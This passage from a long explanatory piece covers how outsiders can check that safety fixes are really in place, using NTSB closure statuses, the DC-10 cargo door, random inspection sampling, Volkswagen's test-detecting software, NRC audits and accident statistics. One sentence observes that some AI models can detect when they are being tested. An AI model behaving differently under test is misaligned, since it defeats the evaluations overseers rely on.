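Going to court may not make a government keep its promise. After the first Grenfell report, the prime minister accepted in principle its recommendations to central government, including evacuation plans for disabled residents. The Home Office later decided the plans would be impractical and too costly. Claimants argued that the promise bound the Home Office, but in 2023 the High Court found that a lawful consultation had met any expectation the promise had created. Harland, whose article describes the case,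 represented the government.

Publicity has some effect. Comrie said that press coverage of his annual reports kept agencies under pressure, and the trade press recorded that the FAA missed its own date for the fuel-tank rule. But journalists do better with dates and published findings than with a general suspicion that nothing has changed.

### When checking becomes paperwork

Adding another checker can also make matters worse. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued this in *The Audit Society* (1997), his book about the spread of auditing through British public life. An auditor can rarely observe directly whether a hospital is good or a factory is safe. It is much easier to check whether the organisation has a quality-control system and whether its records are in order. Organisations learn to produce the records, the auditor reports that all is well,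 and the public is reassured by a check that may have covered very little of the actual work.

Power described two ways auditing goes wrong. In "decoupling", a compliance office keeps the auditors satisfied while everyone else carries on as before. In "colonisation", the audit changes the work for the worse, because people start working to meet the measure instead of its purpose.

Victoria came close to both decoupling and colonisation. The control centre that was ready only on paper is a small case of decoupling. The risk of colonisation came from the royal commission's target of burning 5% of public land each year, about 390,000 hectares, to reduce the fuel available to bushfires. Comrie warned in 2012 that pursuing a total area could distract the state from the places where fire most threatened people, and advised it to reconsider the target. A monitor who checked only the number of hectares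 burned would have been enforcing a poor measure of public safety.

Power's book argues from examples and doesn't measure how often audits fail. The lack of names and dates after the Lakanal House fire showed that paperwork has value. A checker therefore seems to need both the records and the means to investigate beyond them.

A checker should have a legal right to obtain documents and enter sites. It should choose which sites to visit, and preferably visit them without warning. It should be able to decide when to publish, and to say that an action has failed to achieve its purpose even when the agency has done what it promised. The agency should have to reply. The checker's funding should not depend on the agency, and should last beyond the final deadline.

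No single candidate in the table has all of this, so it makes sense to combine them. Norris suggested pairing an independent body, which would do the detailed monitoring, with a parliamentary committee that could summon the minister when something went wrong. The National Audit Office and the Commons Public Accounts Committee already work this way. The independent body would still have to send people out to check, as Comrie did, and it should publish how many claims of completion they inspected and how many it accepted on the agency's word. A government tracker could start today by adding a column that shows who last saw each fix in place and when.

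## Tracking each promise until it is closed

The NTSB's public database has no such column, but it is much older and more detailed than the British tracker, with recommendations going back to 1967. Each entry contains the recommendation's text, addressee, status, and dates of issue and closure, along with the letters exchanged between the board and the addressee, sometimes several dozen (Roggow, 2025, *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*). The letters are often the most useful part for an outsider, because the status gives only the board's judgment of them.

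### From recommendation to closure

The board may address a recommendation to a regulator, a manufacturer or a trade association. It marks a recommendation as urgent if more people could soon die in the same way. In 2008 the NTSB said that recipients should typically carry out urgent recommendations within a year.

By law, the US transportation secretary must reply within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, some or none of the recommendation. Private companies have no such duty. The board's staff assess the reply and draft a letter giving the recommendation a status, which the board members must approve. The status can change several times as more letters arrive, but only a vote of the members can close a recommendation. The table paraphrases the NTSB's definitions.

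| Status | When the board uses it | What has changed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Open—Await Response | Automatically, on issue | Nothing that the board knows of |
| Open—Response Received | A reply has arrived, but the members have not approved an assessment of it | Not yet judged |
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans to do what the board asked | Perhaps nothing |
| Open—Acceptable Alternate Response | The recipient plans something else that would meet the same objective | Perhaps nothing |
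| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees, offers a poor alternative or is too slow, and the board wants it to think again | Not what the board asked for |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient's response indicates that it has done what the board asked | The requested change, by the recipient's account |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The response indicates that it has met the objective in another way | A different change, by the recipient's account |
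| Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action | The response indicates that it has done more than the board envisioned | The requested change and more, by the recipient's account |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient still disagrees and the board gives up, or too much time has passed | Not what the board asked for |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied | Nothing that the board knows of |
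| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient persuades the board that the recommendation was mistaken, unnecessary or wrongly addressed | Perhaps nothing |
| Closed—No Longer Applicable | Events have overtaken it, for instance because a company has shut down | The problem may have gone away |
| Closed—Superseded | A newer recommendation includes the parts that still matter | Perhaps nothing, since the request continues under a new number |

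Only three of the eight closed statuses mean that the recipient has reported doing the job.

### What the board checks before it closes an item

The definition of "Closed—Acceptable Action" depends on what the recipient's response "indicates", so it matters whether the board checks anything beyond that response. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, staff monitor implementation by evaluating responses. In 2025 they analysed 132 responses, held 62 meetings with stakeholders, and followed up with 138 emails and phone calls. The report does not list site inspections among these activities. In its *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, a page of successes, the board urges recipients to keep it informed of their progress.

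Sometimes the board asks only for a document. In March 2025 PHMSA, the pipeline regulator, followed a board recommendation by publishing a bulletin that encouraged pipeline companies to adopt a formal system for managing safety risks. Anyone can confirm that the bulletin exists, but the recommendation didn't cover whether any company changed its practices.

A recommendation may also be closed with a document that commits people to little. After a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the board asked the county's emergency agency to update its plans. The agency has no legal power over local responders, so its new plan only recommends sending any cargo list it obtains straight to the commanders at the scene. The board counts its own recommendation as fully implemented, which is fair, but nobody will know whether the plan works until there is an exercise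 or another derailment.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates accidents at chemical plants, goes slightly further than the NTSB, which describes its own monitoring as lasting until closure. The CSB closes a recommendation when the recipient has provided "evidence of appropriate action". According to the CSB's *Recommendation Statuses*, it also surveys recipients periodically on whether they still follow its major closed recommendations. The surveys may alert the CSB to a fix that has lapsed, but both the evidence and the survey answers come from the recipient, so this is weaker than an inspection.

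### One list, three success rates

Suppose an investigator has issued 100 recommendations. Recipients have completed 60 acceptably, the investigator has closed ten as unacceptable and ten as superseded, and 20 are still open. The investigator can report any of three success rates:

- 60 out of all 100 issued, or 60%
- 60 out of the 80 closed, or 75%
- 60 out of the 70 closed with a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable, or 86%

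All three figures are arithmetically correct. The 60% figure measures how much of the requested work is done, although it makes no allowance for recommendations issued only last month. The higher figures cover only closed cases, and difficult cases tend to stay open longest. If all 20 open recommendations eventually closed as unacceptable, the 75% would fall to 60% and the 86% to 67%. The simplest way to avoid misleading readers is to publish all four counts.

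The same thing can happen with a real list. In July 2019 the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations from its list of priorities. Six had ended acceptably and one unacceptably. The NTSB closed the eighth because a later recommendation had superseded it, and eDriving, a driver-safety company, reported that the later one was still open. The success rate was therefore 75% if one counts the eighth and 86% if one doesn't.

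The board's best-known figure is 82%. In its 2025 annual report, this is the share of its "over 13,000" closed recommendations that were implemented. Roughly 70% of the more than 15,700 recommendations it has issued have been implemented, though the rounded totals don't allow much precision. AIN's *NTSB*, a trade news item from the mid-2000s, also gave 82%, but as a share of the more than 12,100 recommendations issued by then, 989 of which were still open. If that was correct, about 89% of the closed recommendations had been implemented. Either the board's record has worsened since then, or the 82% in the news item was also a share of closed recommendations.

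Annual figures can also be hard to compare. The board's annual report gives 113 acceptable and 12 unacceptable closures in 2025, while its website gives 67 and nine, probably because the report counts a recommendation once for each recipient. The report gives 131 new recommendations in most places but 302 where it counts recipients. Dividing the 113 closures by the 131 new recommendations would therefore be meaningless.

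The overall rate also hides differences between recipients. Of the 2025 closures with a verdict, 90% were acceptable, but the FAA had nine acceptable and six unacceptable. Fifteen closures are too few to establish a trend. *Up in the Air* (Featherston, Sterman and colleagues), an analysis by InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center at Indiana University, covers a longer period. It found that the board had sent the FAA 1,396 aviation recommendations since 2000. Nearly 25% had closed as unacceptable or superseded. Another 187 were open, about a third of them with an unacceptable response, and 15 had been open for more than a decade.

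If those 187 all date from the same period, the FAA has satisfied the board on at most about 63% of the total. But the 25% combines refusals with recommendations that the board replaced, so it isn't a refusal rate.

An unacceptable status also doesn't prove that the regulator was wrong. Randy Babbitt, a former FAA head, told the reporters that the agency must weigh costs against benefits before it makes a rule, while the board can recommend whatever it thinks safest. One recommendation from 2016 asks for flight data recorders and monitoring on all charter and air-taxi flights. At least 19 people have died in later accidents that led the board to repeat its concerns. Their deaths are a good reason to reconsider the recommendation, but they don't show that recorders would have saved those people.

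### Giving every recommendation the same time

The GAO avoids some of this confusion when it tracks its own recommendations to federal agencies. Agencies must tell Congress within 180 days what they have done, and GAO staff review progress at least once a year. The GAO reports the share of recommendations from four years before that agencies have carried out. In the early 2020s this was usually about three-quarters, against a target of 80%.

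This method gives every recommendation the same amount of time, and leaving a difficult one open doesn't improve the rate. If the 100 recommendations in the example were all four years old, the GAO's method would give 60%. Comparing the GAO's rate with the NTSB's 82% isn't fair, because the NTSB's rate has no time limit and leaves out open cases.

The four-year limit penalizes slow but important work. It would have counted the fuel-tank rule, which took twelve years, as a failure. The rate also gives a minor change to a form as much weight as a new rule. Both bodies report on the success of their own advice, which gives them some reason to recommend what agencies will accept. An outsider can at least apply the GAO's method to the NTSB's list, because the database gives dates of issue and closure.

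### Fifty recommendations after a collision

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board finished its investigation a year later with 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

In one recommendation, the board asks the FAA to require ADS-B In. Aircraft in busy airspace must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and warns pilots about nearby traffic. The board's simulation showed that ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The board has recommended requiring it since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*.

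Six months after the final report, the board's chair said "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). She didn't say how many recommendations were open, so an outsider would have had to look up the number. By the time of her statement, the FAA and the Army had already agreed to close a helicopter route near the airport and to stop relying on pilots to keep aircraft apart by sight, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026).

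In September the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, explains that the label covers disagreement, inadequate alternatives and delay, so the FAA had not necessarily refused all 11 recommendations. On ADS-B In, it had neither refused nor said it would write a rule. The FAA's head had told Reuters in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The other 22 are not necessarily finished either, since an acceptable response may be only a plan.

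By early December 2026 the ADS-B In requirement was still not law. House and Senate leaders had agreed on it in principle in November but had not settled the rules for military aircraft. The Army had planned to resume helicopter training near the airport in December, but it postponed the flights after lawmakers and the board objected and was now aiming for January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The FAA said it had not received a formal request and would review the safety of the flights if it did.

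In the ADS-B In recommendation, the board asks the FAA to require the equipment, so it could close the recommendation as acceptable when the FAA issues a rule, possibly years before airlines have installed anything. An outsider who wants to know whether pilots can see nearby traffic will have to keep counting the aircraft that have the equipment after the recommendation closes. The FAA may not do this reliably itself. A National Academies study published in November found that the agency had not consistently evaluated whether its corrective actions worked, according to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*.

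### Signs of a false closure

A tracker can show an item as closed when the danger remains. Four signs should make an outsider look more closely.

- Somebody has moved the deadline. After the Lakanal House fire, officials repeatedly postponed their discussion paper without telling the public. NTSB recommendations seldom have a deadline to move, and Roggow points out that investigators may lack the authority to set one. The outsider can still count the years since the date of issue, and save a copy of the tracker every few months to catch changed dates.

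- Several items have become one. Merging can be sensible when a newer recommendation is better, but it removes an old failure from the open list and restarts the clock. The remedy is to carry the original date over to the new item and check that each part of the old request is still there.

- The recipient has counted a plan as an action. In September the FAA reported that it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities. A review may lead to a safer route, but it doesn't move any helicopters. The NRC has found failed closures among its own past recommendations too. It helps to look at the verbs: "will revise", "is reviewing" and "has begun" all describe unfinished work.

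- The only evidence is a letter from the body that had to act. The GAO's field checks covered only five recommendations, but they were enough to show that a tracking system can be wrong. Until somebody independent has seen the change, the outsider should record it as reported, not confirmed.

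## Inspecting whether the fix is in place and works

The weakest evidence that an operator has made a change is a document recording it. An inspector's observation of the change is stronger, and a successful test under realistic conditions is strongest.

In the invented depot example, the regulator ordered automatic shut-off valves. A signed certificate shows only that someone vouched for the work. An inspector on site can spot a missing valve, but a valve can look normal even if nobody has connected it to its sensor. To find out whether it works, the inspector has to ask the crew to fill the tank at normal pumping speed and watch whether the flow stops in time. An outsider reading that a fix is "complete" should ask whether it was certified, inspected or tested.

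### The DC-10 cargo door

The DC-10 was a wide-body airliner made by McDonnell Douglas. Its rear cargo door opened outwards, so in flight the air pressure inside pushed against the latches. An electric motor drove hooks around rollers on the door sill. A ground handler then pulled down a handle, which slid locking pins behind the hooks and closed a small vent. If the hooks had not gone all the way round, the pins would not fit, so the handle was supposed to stay up and leave the vent open, which would keep the aircraft from pressurising.

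On 12 June 1972, a handler in Detroit used his knee to force down the cargo door handle of an American Airlines DC-10 when it would not close normally. The door came off at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. The cabin floor above the hold partly collapsed, damaging the control cables running through it. The crew managed to land, and 11 of the 67 people aboard had minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA Near Windsor* (1973), tests showed that about 120 pounds of force would stow the handle even with the pins out of place. The force also bent a tube, which could touch a switch and turn off the cockpit warning light.

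The board asked the FAA to require a lock that made it physically impossible to stow the handle unless the pins were in, and vents between the cabin and the hold so that losing a door would not collapse the floor. The FAA's head, John Shaffer, replied the next day that all operators were checking their doors and would make the necessary modifications within 300 hours. He added that complete venting might not be feasible.

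The FAA had not ordered anyone to make the fix. It acknowledges that it drafted an airworthiness directive, then accepted McDonnell Douglas's proposal to issue service bulletins instead. A service bulletin is a manufacturer's instruction, which an airline may ignore unless the regulator makes it compulsory. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* called the arrangement "a gentleman's agreement" and added that FAA inspectors knew a cargo hatch had already blown off during tests in 1970.

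McDonnell Douglas never officially explained why it opposed a directive, but Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* suggested that it wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new aircraft. The FAA also had a legal duty to promote aviation, and *DC-10 Case* argues that a directive would have helped the rival manufacturer Lockheed. Shaffer told Time that a bulletin was as effective as a directive. Many airlines did follow bulletins voluntarily, which supported his claim, but there was already some evidence against it. Thirteen days before the Windsor accident, McDonnell Douglas had recommended heavier wiring for the motors that drove the hooks, because three airlines had reported failures. American had not yet done the work, and nobody could have forced it to act sooner.

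Another bulletin called for a support plate to stop handlers from forcing the handle. McDonnell Douglas's workers had not installed the plate on a DC-10 that the company sold to Turkish Airlines, although its records listed the work as done. Somebody had made only a rough start on the job. The locking pins and the switch for the warning light were also out of adjustment.

On 3 March 1974 this aircraft left Paris for London. At about 11,000 feet the door came off, the floor collapsed and the control cables broke. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people aboard. The man who had closed the door said he noticed nothing unusual. Tests on a similar door supported his account, since the handle went down without excessive force even with these faults. Somebody could have checked the pins through a small window in the door, but nobody looked, and the window was too narrow to give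 a good view.

Four days after the crash, the FAA issued a directive requiring airlines to carry out the existing bulletins. Later directives required a better lock and, on all wide-body airliners, changes to help the floor survive the loss of a door. But the agency did not review the cargo doors of other airliners until 1989, after a door came off a United Airlines 747 and nine passengers died.

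The FAA considers it unclear whether a directive in 1972 would have prevented the Paris crash, because the records wrongly showed that the work was complete. The agency is judging its own decision, but the argument is reasonable, since an airline checking its compliance might have looked at the same records and found nothing wrong. Still, a directive would have made the work compulsory and given inspectors a reason to look at the doors. The French commission of inquiry recommended directives whenever safety was at serious risk, whatever they cost.

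Seeing the plate might not have been enough either, since the commission judged the modifications to the lock inadequate as well as incomplete. The board's 1972 recommendation had already implied a better test, which was to leave the hooks partly closed and try to stow the handle. On the Turkish aircraft the handle would have gone down, showing that the lock did not work. Inspectors could have found problems on other aircraft too, because badly adjusted warning switches were common across the fleet.

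### How many sites to inspect

A regulator that oversees thousands of sites can estimate how widely a fix is in place by inspecting a few dozen. If an inspector visits 59 sites chosen at random and all have the fix, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all sites lack it. If 5% of sites lacked the fix, each randomly chosen site would have a 95% chance of having it, and the chance that all 59 did would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The chance would be even lower if more than 5% of sites lacked the fix. Visiting 58 sites is just too few because the chance is then 5.1%.

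In a country with 10,000 sites, nearly 500 could still lack the fix. Ruling out a smaller share of unfixed sites takes more visits, roughly three divided by that share.

| Share of sites lacking the fix that the inspector wants to rule out | Random inspections needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

These figures assume that the inspector always notices a missing fix. If inspectors overlook half of them, ruling out a 5% rate of missing fixes takes 119 visits instead of 59. The figures also assume that no visit finds a missing fix. A regulator that wants to allow for one needs 93 visits instead of 59, and it has to choose that number before it starts. Otherwise it could keep inspecting until the results looked acceptable.

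The arithmetic is different for a small group of sites because each inspection noticeably reduces the number left. Suppose three of 60 sites lack the fix. After 38 random inspections, 22 sites remain, and the chance that all three are among them is 22/60 × 21/59 × 20/58, or 4.5%. The inspector therefore has a better than 95% chance of finding at least one. After 37 inspections, the chance of missing all three is still 5.2%. If only one site lacked the fix, the inspector would need to visit 57 of the 60 for a 95% chance of finding it. It would then make more sense to visit them all, as the NRC did when it checked the new pool gauges after Fukushima.

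This sampling works only if every site has the same chance of being selected. If the operator nominates the sites, or the inspector prefers those near a railway station, 59 good results describe only the nominated or convenient sites. A remote, understaffed depot is probably harder to reach and more likely to have skipped the work. The regulator should choose sites at random from a complete list that the operator did not compile. It can also visit sites that look suspicious, but it should count those results separately.

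The visits should be unannounced because a depot with two weeks' notice can reconnect an alarm that has been off for a year. Surprise matters less for a change that takes months to make. Some tests need notice because the crew has to stop work. For those tests, the regulator can tell every site to be ready during a certain month and name the chosen sites on the morning of the visit.

### When the test is recognisable

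Even a large random sample is useless if the equipment behaves differently during the test. From 2008 until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did this. US and European regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. All of these cars could have passed in the laboratory, whether regulators tested 59 or 5,000.

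The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed this while trying to show Europeans that diesel cars built for the stricter American rules were clean. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so diesel technology was not to blame. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in the California regulator's laboratory.

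Volkswagen blamed technical problems and in December 2014 recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. The Californian regulator tested updated cars, in the laboratory and on the road, rather than accepting the recall as the corrective action, and found only a limited improvement. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California then told Volkswagen that they would not approve the 2016 models without an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software behind it.

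That month the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet, but did not describe the tests in advance. The European Union was already preparing an on-road test, which it applied to new models from September 2017. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and it later lowered this to 1.43 times. Since 2020 EU countries have also had to check a minimum number of cars already on sale, and the European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

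The European rules specify the permitted range of temperatures, speeds and routes, so a manufacturer could still design for that range and neglect everything outside it. An undisclosed test is harder to cheat, but an honest manufacturer may complain that it can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen. A regulator can largely answer this complaint by publishing the limit and keeping only the route and date secret. The same difficulty arises with some AI models, which can detect that they are being tested.

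### How the NRC audits its licensees' promises

The NRC has a regular procedure for checking promises made by its licensees, the owners of nuclear plants. A licensee may promise the agency in writing to take a particular action, such as replacing the screens on an emergency sump, often to support a request to change its licence. These commitments are not legally binding. If a licensee breaks one, the NRC can request an explanation through a "Notice of Deviation", which is milder than a notice that the licensee has violated a rule.

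The licensee keeps the list of its own commitments. Every three years, the NRC project manager for the plant checks a sample of them to see whether the licensee has done what it said it would. Part of this work is comparing documents. At the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, for instance, NRC staff found that the licensee's procedure for tracking commitments generally followed the official guidance closely.

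In 2011 the NRC Office of the Inspector General examined these audits for its *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments*, reading 88 audit reports, interviewing 54 NRC staff and watching three audits. About half of the project managers said they would not physically inspect whether the licensee had carried out a commitment, although all the branch chiefs interviewed thought project managers should. One of the three audits took place at NRC headquarters, where nobody could have looked at the plant. At the second, the project manager confirmed that the licensee had completed a commitment and said the review stopped there. At the third, the project manager asked for more documents to make sure that the licensee had also changed everything the commitment affected.

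More fundamentally, the NRC had no complete list of commitments to sample from, so even random selection could not find commitments that were not listed. Of 20 project managers, eight searched only the agency's document system, four used only lists they had made themselves, and the rest combined sources. One audit missed a whole year of commitments, and the project manager saw no need to add them because the licensee did its own internal audits. In 2007, NRC inspectors came across a safety-significant commitment from 1979 that the licensee had still not completed.

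Seven staff members described commitments as a "gentleman's agreement" or as "icing on the cake". But the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that staff had approved some licence changes only because of a commitment, although NRC managers believed that nothing important depended on commitments. One licensee had promised to run its reactor at lower power than its licence allowed. Staff said that breaking this promise could have affected safety, and an NRC lawyer agreed that the limit belonged in the licence. The inspector general did not search systematically for such cases, so it is unclear how common they were.

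Lochbaum (2011), in *NRC Doesn't Know the Meaning of Commitment*, complained that "commitment" meant different things to different NRC staff. He was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, but the inspector general's interviews support his complaint. The audit also led to five recommendations, including clearer instructions on sampling and on checking the plant itself. Dingbaum (2013), in *Status of Recommendations*, closed the last two based on the agency's written response. The inspector general's office may have had good reasons to accept that response, but an outsider would still want to know how many project managers now check the plants themselves.

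### The cost of looking

Inspection takes skilled people away from other work, and the operator may have to shut down equipment for a realistic test. Taking apart a working system can also introduce a new fault. The operator's staff see the equipment every day and know its history. Their reports can cover every site, and they can report a failure the morning after it happens, while an inspector may not return for three years. If a regulator treats every report as a probable lie, operators may also stop volunteering bad news.

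These are good reasons to require operators to report, but weak reasons never to check the reports. The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the size of the industry. If a visit costs £2,000, 59 visits cost £118,000, whether there are 5,000 depots or 50,000. The regulator can have operators report on every site, with photographs and serial numbers, and then inspect a random sample to see how often the reports are right. If operators claim that every valve is in place and inspectors find four of 59 missing, the regulator has evidence that some of the unchecked reports are wrong too.

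An operator that admits to being three months late should face a lighter penalty than one that reports work it hasn't done. Otherwise, a late operator's best option is to certify that the work is finished and hope that nobody inspects it.

An operator's report that a fix is in place may be enough if a missing fix would do little harm. The regulator should judge this by what could happen if the report is wrong, not by the size of the job. The DC-10's support plate was a small part, but it was meant to protect a lock that passengers' safety depended on.

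## Measuring whether the danger fell

A fix can be in place and pass every test without making accidents rarer, because it may address only a minor cause or create a new hazard. Counting accidents before and after the fix may not show whether it worked, since major accidents are rare even when nobody has fixed anything. Commercial nuclear power had no major accidents in its first fifteen years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader's review of a history of nuclear risk assessment. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania followed in 1979.

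### What a quiet decade can show

Statisticians usually start from the Poisson model, which assumes that accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate. The model needs a measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened, such as reactor-years, flights or agent runs. If the average number of accidents for a given exposure is m, the probability of exactly k accidents is e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The probability of no accidents simplifies to e⁻ᵐ.

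Suppose an industry averages one major accident every ten years, slightly below the rate the FAA forecast for fuel-tank explosions. The regulator reforms its rules, and ten years pass without an accident. Even if the reform did nothing, the chance of a decade without an accident was e⁻¹, or 37%.

Researchers conventionally reject an explanation when it would produce such a result no more than 5% of the time. To reject "nothing changed", the regulator therefore needs e⁻ᵐ to fall to 0.05, which happens when m is about three. At one accident every ten years, that takes about 30 accident-free years.

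The same step gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If no accident has happened in exposure T, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is 3/T, because any higher rate would have produced at least one accident with a probability of 95% or more.

| Accident-free years | Chance of this if the rate is still one in ten years | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | One every 3.3 years |
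| 20 | 14% | One every 6.7 years |
| 30 | 5% | One every 10 years |
| 60 | 0.2% | One every 20 years |

Ten years without an accident are still compatible with an accident rate three times as high as before the reform. The regulator would need 60 years without an accident to show, from that evidence alone, that the rate had at least halved.

### Detecting a real improvement

A reform that halved the accident rate would usually fail the 30-year test. It would leave an average of 1.5 accidents every 30 years, so the chance of having none in that time would be only 22%. If there were an accident, critics would probably call the reform a failure. A fairer test is whether there were fewer accidents than the old rate would have produced.

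The chance that a test detects a real improvement of a given size is its power, and researchers often aim for 80%. Let n be the number of accidents that the old rate would produce during the test. In the Poisson model, counts typically stray from their average by about its square root. If nothing has changed, the count will be below n − 1.645√n about 5% of the time, so the regulator can claim success only below that line. If the rate has halved, the count will average n/2, and 80% of the time it will stay below n/2 + 0.84√(n/2). The test is long enough when the two limits meet:

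n − 1.645√n = n/2 + 0.84√(n/2)

This simplifies to √n = 4.48, so n is about 20. At one accident every ten years, 20 expected accidents take 200 years.

The square-root shortcut is rough for such small numbers, but exact Poisson probabilities give almost the same answer. Over 200 years, the regulator could claim success if there were 12 or fewer accidents. The chance of that is 3.9% if the rate hasn't changed and 79.2%, just under the target, if it has halved. Over 195 years, with the same limit of 12, the chances are 4.9% and 81%.

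Even if a reform removed nine-tenths of the danger, showing this way that the danger fell would take about 47 years, allowing for one accident. These calculations also assume that the old accident rate is known. A regulator that has to estimate it from a few past accidents will need even longer.

### Counting precursors

Since nobody can wait 200 years, it makes sense to count precursors, which are more frequent. A precursor is a lesser event that could have become an accident if more had gone wrong. In the invented depot example, an overfill that doesn't catch fire is a precursor.

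If precursors happened 20 times a year before the reform, the old rate would produce the necessary 20 events in one year instead of 200 years. The regulator can use the same limit, so if 12 or fewer precursors occur in the year after the reform, it is hard to argue that nothing changed.

This works only if the precursors share the accident's cause. Suppose only ten of the 20 come from the fault the regulator fixed. A fix that halves those ten lowers the yearly average to 15, and the chance of seeing 12 or fewer is then only 27%. The remaining precursors must also be no more likely to turn into accidents than the old ones were. A reform that prevents small overfills but not large ones would reduce the count far more than it reduced the risk of an accident at the depots.

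The NRC has a well-developed system for counting precursors at nuclear plants. According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff screen every event report plants must file and analyse those that look serious. If equipment was out of order, they calculate how much this raised the probability of damage to the reactor core while it lasted. If there was an event such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that core damage would have followed.

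An event generally counts as a precursor if the calculated probability is at least one in a million, although the threshold for actual upsets is higher at some plants. The NRC calls a precursor important at one in 10,000 and significant at one in 1,000. Anyone can search the results in a public database. Precursor data also exist for other industries. For example, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Precursor Safety Data Publications* include reports on failures of offshore well control equipment.

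US nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Staff analysed 24 of the reported events and classed nine as precursors. They found a tenth through an inspection. At South Texas 1, for example, a loss of outside power shut down the reactor in July, and staff put the chance of core damage at four in a million.

The programme recorded 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. The yearly rate showed no statistically significant trend (p = 0.6). If the underlying rate were steady, a trend at least this strong would appear about 60% of the time. Hunter takes the lack of a significant increase as a sign that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working.

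That conclusion is stronger than 74 events can support. If the rate had risen by a quarter between the first five years and the last five, a simple comparison of the two halves would have detected the rise only about one time in five. Failures of emergency diesel generators may be an example of a missed rise. They caused 16 precursors in three years, which equalled the highest number on record, but the ten-year trend was not statistically significant.

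The only statistically significant trend was a decline at boiling-water reactors. But Hunter tested nine groups of events, and nine independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time. An outsider could reasonably treat both the decline and the generator failures as leads to follow up. Another lead from the same report is that when inspectors traced a precursor to a failing by the plant, the usual reasons were inadequate procedures and an ineffective programme for correcting known problems.

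### How the figures mislead

Regulators tend to act after a bad year, and a bad year is often partly bad luck. The following year will probably be better whatever they do, because of regression to the mean. The US Navy had 15 aviation mishaps in its most serious class in fiscal 2022 and seven in 2023, according to the Naval Safety Command (2025). If the Navy had started a safety programme between the two, it could have claimed that the programme cut these mishaps by more than half. Yet the yearly counts from 2016 to 2025 vary no more than the Poisson model predicts for a constant rate. Comparing later results with a baseline from before the bad year helps avoid this mistake. The average for 2016 to 2021 was 10.7, and a steady rate of 10.7 produces seven or fewer mishaps in about one year out of six.

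Exposure can change as well. In fiscal 2025 the Navy had 12 of these mishaps, 11% more than its ten-year average. The rate per flight hour was further above average, at 21%, apparently because the Navy flew less. For the same reason, comparing breaches by AI agents from year to year would require the number of agent runs.

Changes in reporting are harder to detect. Suppose 40 precursors happen each year and operators report half of them, so the regulator sees 20. If a reform cuts the true number to 25 but operators now report 80%, the regulator still sees 20, and the figures don't show the improvement. If the reform only frightens operators with new penalties, so that they report 30% of the 40, the regulator sees 12 and wrongly concludes that the danger fell. An outsider can look for changes in reporting by comparing trends in events that staff could keep quiet about with trends in events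 that are difficult to hide, such as automatic reactor shutdowns.

Delays in the regulator's office can make recent years look safer than they were. The NRC did not identify a fiscal 2023 event at a Kansas City hospital as a possible "abnormal occurrence", its term for the events it must report to Congress, until July 2025. It attributed the delay to an oversight by staff and expects frequent reviews of its database to prevent a repeat. Outsiders can check whether the reviews work by comparing the dates of events with the dates on which the agency identified them.

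Less inspection may also mean that fewer precursors are found. The NRC rated itself red on completing its routine reactor inspections in 2025, and a government shutdown left some of them undone, according to an NRC budget document. Inspection findings determined the classification of eight of the ten precursors in 2024. The plants had reported seven of those eight events themselves, so the effect may be small, but it's worth checking before treating a lower count for 2025 as an improvement.

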